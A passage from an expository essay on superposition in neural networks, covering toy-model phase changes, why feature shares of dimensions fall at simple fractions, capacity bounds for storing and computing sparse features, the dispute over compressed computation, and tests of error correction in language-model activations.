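In this example, sparsity and the ReLU let the features share dimensions, and quantised feature values contribute nothing. A linear probe for a feature may therefore get a mediocre score even though a later layer with a ReLU could read the feature almost perfectly.

### Ignored, given a dimension, or sharing one

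Elhage and colleagues trained the two-feature network with the importance of the first feature fixed at 1, varying that of the second from 0.1 to 10 and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The network either left out the second feature, gave it the whole dimension and left out the first, or stored both as an antipodal pair. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and the researchers called this a phase change, by analogy with ice and water.

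Comparing three candidates, $[1, 0]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[1, -1]$, gives the approximate boundaries. If the second feature has importance $I$ and values are uniform, the antipodal pair $[1, -1]$ has a loss of $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. Ignoring the second feature, as $[1, 0]$ does, gives a loss of $I\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$, provided that the bias supplies that feature's average value. The two losses are equal at $p \approx 0.57$ for equally important features, and at $p \approx 0.16$ when the second feature has a tenth of the importance. On/off features of equal importance have to be rarer, with $p$ below $1/3$, before sharing gives the lower loss. The optimal weights jump at the crossing because the best candidate changes there and there is no intermediate option.

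The jump arises partly from considering only three candidates. In a comment published with the study, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss of this network exactly, without biases. He found that in one part of the diagram the best weights change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurry area where the three regions meet. He also found a fourth outcome when both features are important and not very sparse. In this case both weights are about 0.71, and the network's output does not distinguish the two features.

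The boundaries also depend on the design of the network. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions. Researchers there went on to analyse a variant with a quadratic objective, which Shi and colleagues review. In that variant, features share dimensions only if their distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve, more exactly if

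$$\frac{E[f^4]}{E[f^2]^2} > 3.$$

A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability $p$, and otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, which exceeds the threshold of 3 for sharing dimensions when $p < 1/3$. Sparsity matters in this model because it produces heavy tails.

None of these networks has neurons in the strict sense, because no non-linear function is applied to $h$. In another variant, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to $h$ itself. This variant had ten features and five neurons, and they kept the best of 1,000 trained networks for each setting. As the features became sparser, the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several. Over certain ranges of sparsity, the weight configuration of the best solution stayed exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues consider this variant weak, because the extra ReLU does nothing useful and training finds weights that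 avoid its effect where possible.

### Why the shares are simple fractions

A feature's dimensionality $D_i$, its share of the available dimensions, makes it possible to look at many features at once. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the earlier formula by $\|w_i\|^2$ simplifies it to

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

For an antipodal pair of unit vectors, the squared dot products are both 1, so $D_i = 1/2$. For the triangle of 120° arrows, the share was 2/3. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with the two directions at 72° and −0.81 with the two at 144°. The denominator is $1 + 2 \cdot 0.31^2 + 2 \cdot 0.81^2 = 2.5$, so the share is 2/5.

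These are all cases of one rule. Suppose that $k$ directions of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, in the sense that $\sum_j w_j w_j^\top = (k/d)\,I$, where $I$ is here the identity matrix. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame. The denominator for every feature is then $w_i^\top \big(\sum_j w_j w_j^\top\big)\, w_i = k/d$, so that

$$D_i = \frac{d}{k}.$$

The fractions are simple because the groups are small. Two features in one dimension each get 1/2 of a dimension, and four in three dimensions (a tetrahedron) each get 3/4. If 10,000 features shared 500 dimensions as a single group, each would get 0.05, and adding one more dimension would raise that only to 0.0501. Quantised sharing therefore requires features to separate into small, non-overlapping groups.

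Elhage and colleagues' main experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity from run to run. As the features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges, rather than falling steadily. Individual features' shares of a dimension clustered at the values for the pair, triangle, pentagon and tetrahedron, and also at 3/8, the value for a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions. Features that the network ignored had a share of 0.

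"Toy Models of Superposition" explains the shapes by comparison with the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. Arranging features of equal length that interfere with each other is a similar problem, with a somewhat different force between them. Five electrons would form two pyramids joined at a triangular base, and the network's five features in three dimensions form the same shape. Each corner of the triangle has a 2/3 share of a dimension and each of the two tips has 1/2, rather than 3/5 for all five, because the triangle and the pair of tips lie in perpendicular subspaces. Perpendicular groups cannot interfere with each other, which limits how many false signals can add up in one readout.

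The features' shares of the dimensions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) observes that trained toy networks come close to this limit. The paper proves that if a network reaches the limit, its features must fall into separate groups, each a tight frame, and the possible geometries can be classified as a discrete list. The proof does not explain why training should reach the limit, and it allows shares between the simple fractions. Within a group, feature $i$ has share $D_i = \|w_i\|^2/\lambda$ for a constant $\lambda$, so two features have equal shares only if their vectors are equally long.

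A feature's share also affects how easily an attacker can disturb its readout. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to do as much damage as possible. This vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, which is the reciprocal of the share.

### Jumps during training

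Features also move between these fractions abruptly. Elhage and colleagues plotted each feature's share during a training run that ended with every feature in an antipodal pair. Some features jumped between values or swapped places, and the loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of large networks consist of many such jumps. This would link quantised sharing to quantised learning, but the plot covers only one small network.

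Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, investigated what causes the jumps. They simplified the inputs so that exactly one feature is active at a time, the limit of extreme sparsity, and derived an exact formula for the loss. In two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss, where small changes to the weights do not affect the loss to first order. During training, a network can stay near such a point for some time before moving away.

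For six features in two dimensions, the hexagon has a lower loss (0.0482) than a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature (0.0687), but it is also more complex. Chen and colleagues measure complexity by the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which in simple cases is half the number of parameters that a solution fixes. The coefficient is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, two coordinates and one bias.

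Bayesian statistics gives a precise account of how these two quantities trade off. After $N$ training examples, one can ask which region of weight space holds most of the probability. The theory predicts that it is the region with the lowest value of

$$N L + \lambda \ln N,$$

if one leaves aside terms that hardly depend on $N$. With 100 examples, the hexagon's advantage in loss is worth 2.1 and its extra complexity costs 6.9, so the pentagon wins. With 10,000 examples the figures are 205 and 14, and the hexagon wins. Somewhere in between the preference switches, and Chen and colleagues confirmed by sampling that the main predicted switch takes place.

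Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights step by step rather than sampling from this distribution. Chen and colleagues still found the same polygons during training, and each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in estimated complexity. They hypothesise that every such transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. The parallel is suggestive, but training transitions happen as the number of steps grows, while Bayesian transitions happen as the number of examples grows.

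In the hexagon, close packing also distorts graded values. Minimising Chen and colleagues' formula for this arrangement gives directions of length 1.32 and a bias of about −0.62. The network then reconstructs a feature value of 1 as 1.13. It reconstructs any value below about 0.35 as zero, because the bias that filters out interference from the neighbouring directions also filters out weak features.

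### Unequal, correlated and very numerous features

Equal and independent features are a special case, and Elhage and colleagues were sceptical of their own result, which they thought might be "too elegant to be true" and partly a peculiarity of the model. The pentagon's corners shift when one feature becomes rarer, so each feature's share of a dimension can change. The pentagon finally collapses into antipodal pairs at the point where the loss curves for the two arrangements cross. Training often stopped at the worse of the two solutions, so the researchers had to fit each two-dimensional network several times and keep the best. The clean pictures therefore show the optimal solution more reliably than they show the result of a single training run.

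Correlations between features change the arrangement more. Elhage and colleagues gave networks sets of features that always occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. The networks learned to place features from the same set at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there was not. Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set had nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlaps were between the sets. On inputs that contain only one set, such a layer looks as if it has no superposition.

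Correlated features can merge. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon when $p$ was below about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.15, one pair collapsed into a single direction, which carried the sum of the two feature values. A second pair collapsed at around 0.15 to 0.2, and all three had collapsed above 0.25. The same features can therefore occupy different numbers of directions, depending on how often they occur. The hexagon also depends on the correlations, since six independent features did not form one at these levels of sparsity. Six features do form a hexagon in Chen and colleagues' analysis, where no two features are ever active at once.

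Scale may matter even more. *Emergent phases of superposition* trains the same model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active on each input. In a narrow layer, the network gives some features directions of nearly equal length and drops the others, even though all features are statistically identical. As the layer widens, each feature is still either represented or dropped, but the number represented grows continuously until it includes all of them.

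The paper reproduces these results with an approximation that treats the overlaps between represented features as random noise of the smallest size that geometry allows. This approximation predicts the larger network's behaviour without using small polygons, though that does not prove that they are absent. By the rule $D_i = d/k$, one large group of this kind has no preferred fractions. When some features occur more often than others, the network represents the frequent ones first, and the lengths of the directions vary with frequency, so the features' shares of a dimension should spread out further.

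The objective also affects how features share dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the quadratic variant tends to put all its superposed features into one large block in cases where the ReLU network forms small geometric figures, and correlated data can produce clusters and rings.

### What the proofs of 2026 guarantee

Most of the results so far come from experiments or from comparing a few candidate solutions. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove bounds that hold for the best possible weights. Their network differs from the original in three ways: it has no bias, its feature values are symmetric around zero, and it replaces the ReLU with an odd power $t^q$, such as the cube.

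A network that always returns zero has a certain loss, and the bounds concern how far the best weights can reduce it. If no directions overlap, the reduction is of order $pm$, since at most $m$ features contribute. The same holds for a linear network with any weights. If directions may overlap and there are more than $m^q$ features, the best reduction lies between

$$C_1 \min\big(p\,m^q,\; m\,p^{1/q}\big) \quad \text{and} \quad C_2\, p\,m^q,$$

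where the constants do not depend on $p$ or $m$. The two bounds agree, up to the constants, once $p$ is below $m^{-q}$. With the cube and 10 dimensions this means $p < 0.001$, and the reduction is then of order $1{,}000\,p$ instead of $10\,p$. For less sparse features a gap remains between the bounds, and the paper's simulations with 6,000 features did not settle what happens there.

The lower bound comes from an explicit construction that fits $m^q$ unit directions into $m$ dimensions, with no two overlapping by more than about $1/\sqrt m$. A power function leaves a signal of 1 unchanged but shrinks small numbers, so cubing reduces an overlap of 0.3 to 0.027. Interference fades gradually, without any threshold, and the directions form one large set with small overlaps rather than a collection of polygons. In this setting, superposition is beneficial even when feature values are continuous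 and shares are not quantised.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* keeps the ReLU and the bias but sets a different goal, which is for the output to be non-zero for exactly the active features. This is possible only if active features cannot be arbitrarily weak, so the paper restricts feature values to 0 and 1. To see why, suppose that every pair of directions overlaps by at most $\mu$ and that $k$ features are active. The readout of an inactive feature is at most $k\mu$, and that of an active one is at least $1 - (k-1)\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, these limits are 0.5 and 0.6, and a bias of −0.55 separates them. If an active feature could have the value 0.3, its readout might fall well below 0.55.

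When there are many more features than dimensions, the overlaps cannot be much smaller than $1/\sqrt m$, so recovery can be guaranteed for every possible combination of up to about $\sqrt m$ active features. For random combinations, the paper proves that recovery works with high probability for up to about $m/\log n$ active features, if the directions overlap little and spread almost evenly. Discreteness does help here, but in the feature values rather than the shares. Both papers study what good weights can achieve, and neither shows that training finds them.

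### Fractions in large trained networks

No one seems to have reported the characteristic fractions in a large trained network. Shi and colleagues survey observed geometries, and their examples of pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra all come from toy models. For language models, they instead list quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that take up several dimensions.

The closest related finding is about classifiers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that, in certain networks trained for unusually long, the final weight matrix has formed a tight frame in which every pair of directions overlaps equally. If $k$ classes span $d$ dimensions in this way, each has a share of $d/k$. But these directions represent output classes, and an input normally belongs to exactly one class, so we can infer little from them about a hidden layer that holds many features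 at once.

The fractions would also be hard to detect in a language model. Computing $D_i$, feature $i$'s share of a dimension, requires every direction that overlaps with the feature, and these directions have to come from a sparse autoencoder or a similar method. If the autoencoder's dictionary contains only one half of an antipodal pair, the share comes out as 1 instead of 1/2. If it contains both halves and a near-copy of the first, the first half's share comes out as about 1/3. The shares therefore depend partly on the dictionary size, which researchers choose, so a cluster near some fraction would need to reappear in dictionaries of different sizes before researchers could treat it as a property of the network.

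## Storing and computing with many overlapping features

A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is enough room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions. Suppose that the layer has $m$ dimensions and that every entry of every feature direction is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random. The overlap (dot product) of two such directions is then an average of $m$ random signs, and the probability that its size exceeds $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Because this probability shrinks exponentially with $m$, the number of directions can grow exponentially with $m$ before any two of them overlap by more than $\mu$. This does not mean that a network can use exponentially many features, because a readout picks up interference from all active features at once, and the network has to compute with its features as well as store them.

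### Why capacity depends on the decoder

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements by assuming that most of the numbers are zero. An activation vector $h = Wf$ contains $m$ such measurements of $n$ feature values. Many different lists $f$ produce the same $h$, and basis pursuit, a standard method, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

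The search improves on dot products in the example with three arrows at 120°. The French text with a dog had the activation vector $(0.5, 0.52)$, and the dot products returned 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Since equal amounts of the three arrows cancel, every list that produces this vector has the form $(0.8+t,\ 0.6+t,\ t)$. If feature values cannot be negative, the sum is smallest at $t = 0$, and the search returns exactly 0.8 and 0.6. The search fails if the features are not sparse. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses the same arrows for red, green and blue. Dark red $(1/3, 0, 0)$ and salmon pink $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ then have the same vector, and basis pursuit returns dark red for both.

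A single layer of a network cannot run such a search. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore separate the claim that activation vectors are sums of feature directions from the claim, which people often treat as the same, that a later layer can read each feature with a dot product. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs for one fixed set of readout directions to recover every feature value to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, whenever at most $k$ features are active with values between −1 and 1. The required number of dimensions is nearly quadratic in $k$ but only logarithmic in $n$, the total number of features.

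The quadratic growth comes from adding up the worst case. Interference from $k$ active features can reach $k$ times the largest overlap, so overlaps of at most $\varepsilon/k$ keep the error within $\varepsilon$. Random directions achieve this with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$m = \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\big(2\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)\big).$$

With 10,000 features, 10 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 18,400 dimensions. Having a hundred times as many features would raise this to about 25,800, while doubling the number of active features instead would raise it to about 73,700.

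No cleverer arrangement does much better. Consider the table that lists how strongly each of the $n$ readouts responds to each of the $n$ features. Its entries are close to 1 on the diagonal, and its rank is at most $m$. A known theorem states that such a table must have a sizeable entry somewhere off the diagonal if $m$ is too small, and the same applies to the smaller table for any large group of features. Garg and colleagues combine this with a result from graph theory to show that some readout must respond noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign, and when those $k$ features are active together, the error exceeds the tolerance. The proof needs $\varepsilon$ to be larger than $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.07 for 10 active features out of a million. (Shi and colleagues state the bound more narrowly, for tolerances below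 1/2 and $k$ at most of the order of $\log n$.)

Garg and colleagues also prove a version for features that are either 0 or 1, where a readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. For $k < \sqrt n$, the lower bound has the same form, and adding a bias and a ReLU does not change it. Quantising features to 0 or 1 therefore does not substantially reduce the number of dimensions that a one-step readout needs in the worst case.

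However, the worst case may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds that the required number of dimensions is proportional to $k \log n$ if the readout only has to work with high probability for a given set of active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* found a similar gap for on/off features.

| Decoder | What it guarantees | Dimensions, up to a constant factor |
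|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, with suitable directions | Exact values for every combination of $k$ active features | $k\log(n/k)$ are enough |
| One linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | Error below $\varepsilon$ for every combination | $k^2\log n$ are enough, $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ are necessary |
| One linear readout with a threshold, on/off features (Garg and colleagues) | Correct on/off answer for every combination | As in the row above |
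| One linear readout (Vompa) | Small error with high probability for a given combination | $k\log n$ are enough |

In each of these cases, storage is limited by how much computation the decoder can do, not by the amount of information. Recording which 10 of a million features are active takes about 178 bits. A layer with 1,000 dimensions could hold 1,000 bits even if later layers could distinguish only two values in each dimension.

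### A thousand dimensions and ten active features

Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features in random directions, and 10 of them are active with the value 1. Two directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference from ten active features is typically about $\sqrt{10} \cdot 0.03 \approx 0.1$ rather than $10 \cdot 0.03 = 0.3$. The readouts therefore scatter around 0 for absent features and around 1 for active ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

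A threshold at 0.5 lies five standard deviations from either group. An absent feature crosses it about once in 3.5 million cases, so with 10,000 features there is one false alarm in roughly 350 inputs. The guarantee for every combination required 18,400 dimensions, but 1,000 are almost always enough here.

Now suppose one feature has the value 0.1. Its readout is 0.1, give or take 0.1, and about 1,600 of the absent features also have readouts above 0.1, so no threshold can pick it out. Stronger graded values are easier to read. If a feature is already known to be active, a later layer can read its value to within about 0.1, which is usually enough to tell 1 from 0.5.

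Only a decoder that reads everything in one step loses the weak feature. A decoder with more steps could first identify the nine strong features, subtract their contributions from the activation vector and read again. This would remove their interference, making the value of 0.1 easy to distinguish from the remaining noise of about 0.003. Vompa's proposed autoencoder, IHT-SAE, also refines its estimates over several steps and recovers features that a linear readout cannot. Overlapping storage therefore does not require on/off values, although a fast decoder works much better with them.

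One might hope that training finds better directions than random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that there is little to gain. If every readout returns its own feature at full strength, the average squared interference between two features cannot fall below

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

In the example this floor is 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.03. Random directions with the best linear readout almost reach it.

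The explanation uses a quantity called leverage. Feature $i$ has leverage $\ell_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i$, and the leverages of all features add up to $m$. The best linear readout for the feature has a total squared interference of $1/\ell_i - 1$. If every feature has a leverage of 0.1, this total is 9, spread over 9,999 other features, which again gives an average of 0.0009. A feature with a leverage of only 0.05 has a total of 19. Uneven leverage therefore raises the average interference.

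Borobia and colleagues measured interference in 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. All 40 had 0.6% to 20% more interference than a matrix of random directions with the same shape. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a network with random weights were almost at the floor, so the excess seems to come from what the language model has learned. A small distance from the floor therefore doesn't show that the features are arranged efficiently.

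The floor applies to recovering exact feature values, which no linear readout can do when features outnumber dimensions. A threshold can still recover exactly whether a feature is on or off, because it discards the interference. This is the main theoretical appeal of on/off features, and it matters more once a network computes with them.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

In an early example of computation with shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with fewer hidden neurons than features to return the absolute value of each feature. Separate circuits would need two ReLUs per feature, one for positive and one for negative values. As Shi and colleagues describe it, several neurons in the trained network jointly compute each output. Where one neuron wrongly excites an output, another inhibits it, and the final ReLU removes the negative remainder.

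*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) develops a more general theory. The basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of $n$ on/off features, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is a contract". A single neuron can compute one AND, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. But with 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would require 499,500 neurons.

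Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires when at least two of those features are active. If there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to a tenth of the features, any two features share about 100 neurons. A later layer reads "French and contract" by averaging the 100 or so neurons that connect to both.

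If only these two features are active, all 100 neurons return 1, and the average is 1. If the text is in French and mentions a dog but is not a contract, only the ten or so neurons that also connect to the dog feature return 1, and the average is about 0.1. If all three features are active, the average is about 1.1. A threshold at 0.5 gives the right answer in all three cases, and the same 10,000 neurons work for all 499,500 pairs. The scheme relies on sparsity, because with twenty active features most neurons would fire on almost every input.

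For a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that the required number of neurons grows only as $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. This is an asymptotic result. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the eighth power of the logarithm to base 2 is already about 25 billion. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons is proportional to $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. (The abstract gives the larger figure of $n^{2/3}$.)

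Hänni and colleagues show that a layer with random weights also makes every pairwise AND readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width. A probe can therefore find "French and contract" in a layer that never learned it, so finding it does not show that the network uses it.

### Why errors need correcting

A single AND that outputs 0.1 instead of 0 does little harm, but thousands of such errors can add up to make features unreadable. Suppose that a layer computes 10,000 features, each with an independent error of about 0.1, and writes them all into 1,000 dimensions along new random directions. The next readout picks up about $0.03 \cdot 0.1$ from each feature, which adds up to an error of roughly 0.3. One more such step brings the error above 1, and the features can no longer be read. If only ten features are present and a threshold sets the others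 to zero before the layer writes them, only those ten interfere with each other and the error falls back to about 0.1.

A threshold works only if no readout falls close to it. Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with two features, one present when $x_1 > 0$ and the other when $x_2 > 0$. A straight line separates present from absent for each feature, but no single layer of ReLUs can make their AND linearly separable, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the line and the layer's output cannot change arbitrarily fast. They therefore require every readout to be within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1.

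Their correction layer uses the function

$$r(x) = 3\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\big],$$

which is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3. A readout of 0.12 becomes 0 and one of 0.9 becomes 1. Between the two limits the function magnifies differences, so that 0.4 becomes 0.2.

The layer saves neurons by sharing them among features instead of applying this function to each feature separately. It gives each feature a new code, with +1 or −1 in about $\sqrt{m/k}$ randomly chosen neurons. Each neuron adds up the readouts of its assigned features, multiplied by these signs, and rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase made of functions like $r$.

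Rounding fails if too many active features meet in one neuron, or if the accumulated errors exceed 1/3. The latter determines the capacity. A neuron combines the readouts of about $n/\sqrt{km}$ features, and if each has an error $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, the total error is about

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{n/\sqrt{km}}.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is at least on the order of $1/\sqrt m$, the total for a fixed $k$ stays small only if $n$ is below $m^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors, a layer with 10,000 neurons could handle about a million features.

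A network of width $m$ that alternates AND layers with correction layers can imitate a very deep logical circuit of width about $m^{3/2}$, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Each correction resets the error to the same low level but does not eliminate interference for good, because the new code also has overlapping directions.

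### How much a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives another construction. At each stage, a linear map estimates the on/off values, a threshold at 1/2 makes them exact, and the network encodes the results again for the next stage. Errors therefore cannot accumulate. For up to two active inputs, the network computes any chosen list of $N$ ANDs with a number of neurons proportional to $\sqrt N \log N$. According to Shi and colleagues, a larger number $k$ of active inputs adds a further factor of about $k\,2^k \log n$, which is already large when $k = 10$.

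They also prove a lower bound by counting. Take a network design that can compute $N$ ANDs in any order, with the parameters determining the order. There are $N!$ orders, and each needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least $\log_2 N!$ bits. For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million parameters of 8 bits each, which would fill a square weight matrix about 1,520 neurons wide. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision needs a width at least on the order of $\sqrt{N \log N}$. The bound still holds, with a different constant, if the network may be wrong on a fixed share (below one half) of the test inputs.

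A layer of width $m$ can therefore store exponentially many features but compute only about $m^2/\log m$ freely chosen new ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies networks trained on the all-pairs task and concludes that networks probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

The lower bound applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in a large family. A single fixed task can need far fewer neurons, so the bound does not conflict with Hänni and colleagues' construction, which computes the ANDs of all $n^2/2$ pairs with about $\sqrt n$ neurons. Because the construction always computes all pairs, its parameters do not have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order, and the readout selects a particular pair.

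### The dispute over compressed computation

All these results describe weights constructed by hand. Evidence on whether training finds similar weights is conflicting for a small model called "compressed computation". In the original version, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, a network with 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 sparse features with positive and negative values and has to return $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$ for each feature $f_i$. The obvious solution gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network reached a lower loss, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

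Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The model places its 100 features along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions and adds the input to the output. Because the directions overlap slightly, the network's real task is to return

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the overlaps. The network can lower its loss by imitating part of $Mf$, which requires no additional ReLU functions. When Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$, the advantage disappeared, even if they continued training from a network that had learned with it. The weights also concentrated on the 50 strongest components of $M$.

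This objection to the original claim seems convincing, although the mechanism is not fully clear. A hand-built solution based on $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern of the losses but not the full advantage, and Shi and colleagues note that they ran each experiment only once.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the random directions and changed the loss. With squared errors, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the errors, it handled all 100 about equally well. The exponent can change which of these solutions has the lower loss. If fifty features have an error of 1 and fifty have none, the total is 50 under either loss. If all hundred have an error of 0.75, the total is about 56 with squares but only about 32 with fourth powers.

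In the new solution, each feature uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributes to ten to twelve features. To test whether this code determines the network's output, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation pattern of one feature to the neurons of another. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. An approximation of the weights with only three adjustable parameters had a loss within 13% of the trained network's.

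Borobia and colleagues also found that the amount of interference depends strongly on the loss. In 400 small networks trained on one family of tasks, training with squared errors produced 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, while training with fourth powers of the errors produced almost exactly the minimum.

The original model is therefore poor evidence for computation in superposition, but the version with the fourth-power loss is fairly good evidence that a small network can learn it. Language models are trained with a different loss, so we can't infer from either version whether they compute in superposition. The second version is interesting here because it computes in superposition with graded features rather than on/off ones. However, its outputs are on average about a fifth too small, and it has only one layer, so errors cannot build up across layers.

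### The argument for on/off values

The theory suggests that feature values in a deep network must be quantised. A network has more features than dimensions, so its features interfere. Because the network reuses these features over several layers, the interference builds up unless the network removes it. It does this with thresholds, which need a gap between the permitted values. Feature values must therefore be on or off, or at least limited to a few levels. Each step of this argument is plausible but open to dispute.

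The evidence that features outnumber dimensions is stronger for some layers than for others. The strongest evidence is about phrases in early layers, and it is extrapolated from a few tested cases. Hänni and colleagues also leave open whether a large share of the features in real networks is sparse. Frequent features may have their own dimensions, and the argument would not apply to them.

A feature can be carried through many layers without picking up interference at each one. The residual stream is a running total, so layer 20 can read a feature that layer 3 wrote even if no layer in between copied it. That readout picks up interference once, from the features present at layer 20. A layer can also rotate the whole activation vector without changing any of the overlaps. Errors accumulate only along chains of computation in which each new feature depends on the previous one, and such chains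 may be much shorter than the network is deep.

How fast errors grow from layer to layer depends on what the layers do. The calculated rise from 0.1 to 0.3 and then above 1 applies when each layer writes out all 10,000 noisy values, but an ordinary ReLU with a negative bias would suppress most of them. Wider layers also help, because interference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. The theorems require correct results for every, or nearly every, sparse input, whereas training minimises an average loss, so a trained network may tolerate some errors.

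A function can remove every error of up to 0.1 only if the permitted values are more than 0.2 apart. If 0.50 and 0.55 were both permitted, for example, a readout of 0.52 could come from either, and the function could not return both. Exact correction is therefore impossible when the permitted values fill a continuous range.

A network may not need exact correction, however. Nearly all features are absent on any given input, so nearly all of the harmful errors are on values that should be zero. Removing those requires a gap only between zero and the smallest permitted active value. The function

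$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.4)$$

returns 0 for every readout below 0.2 and leaves every readout above 0.4 unchanged. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, ten active features cause interference of at most about 0.03. The function removes this from the absent features, while the active ones can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The values of the active features pick up an error of about 0.03 at each step, or 0.1 after nine steps. They lose precision, but they remain graded.

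Hänni and colleagues suggest a similar noise filter for sparse autoencoders that sets small values to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. Applying the function above to every feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which would defeat the purpose of superposition. A deep network would have to apply it to shared neurons, as the correction layer does with rounding. Hänni and colleagues leave extending their theory to graded features to future work, so this alternative is plausible but not yet proved.

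The theorems in Hänni and colleagues, Adler and Shavit, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* do not supply the missing step either, because they all assume that features are 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues think that features with several levels or continuous values may well be common in real networks. Their results show that on/off values are sufficient for long computations in superposition, but not that they are necessary.

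The argument better supports the weaker conclusion that a deep network relying heavily on superposition should suppress weak signals, whether or not strong signals are graded. If the network does suppress weak signals, small changes to an activation vector should largely disappear in later layers, at least along some directions. Researchers can test this without knowing what the features are.

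## Whether language models correct small errors in their activations

Researchers can test for error correction by introducing an error and measuring how much of it remains. They run a language model on a short text and record the activation vector that an early layer produces for the last token. They then replace this vector with a copy moved a small distance in some direction, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with the original run. They repeat this with larger and larger movements.

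A straight movement also changes the vector's length, so many experiments rotate the vector instead. If $a$ is the original vector and $d$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, a rotation by the angle $\alpha$ gives

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha \; a + \sin\alpha \, \|a\| \, d.$$

An angle of 40° may sound modest, but it moves the vector by 68% of its own length.

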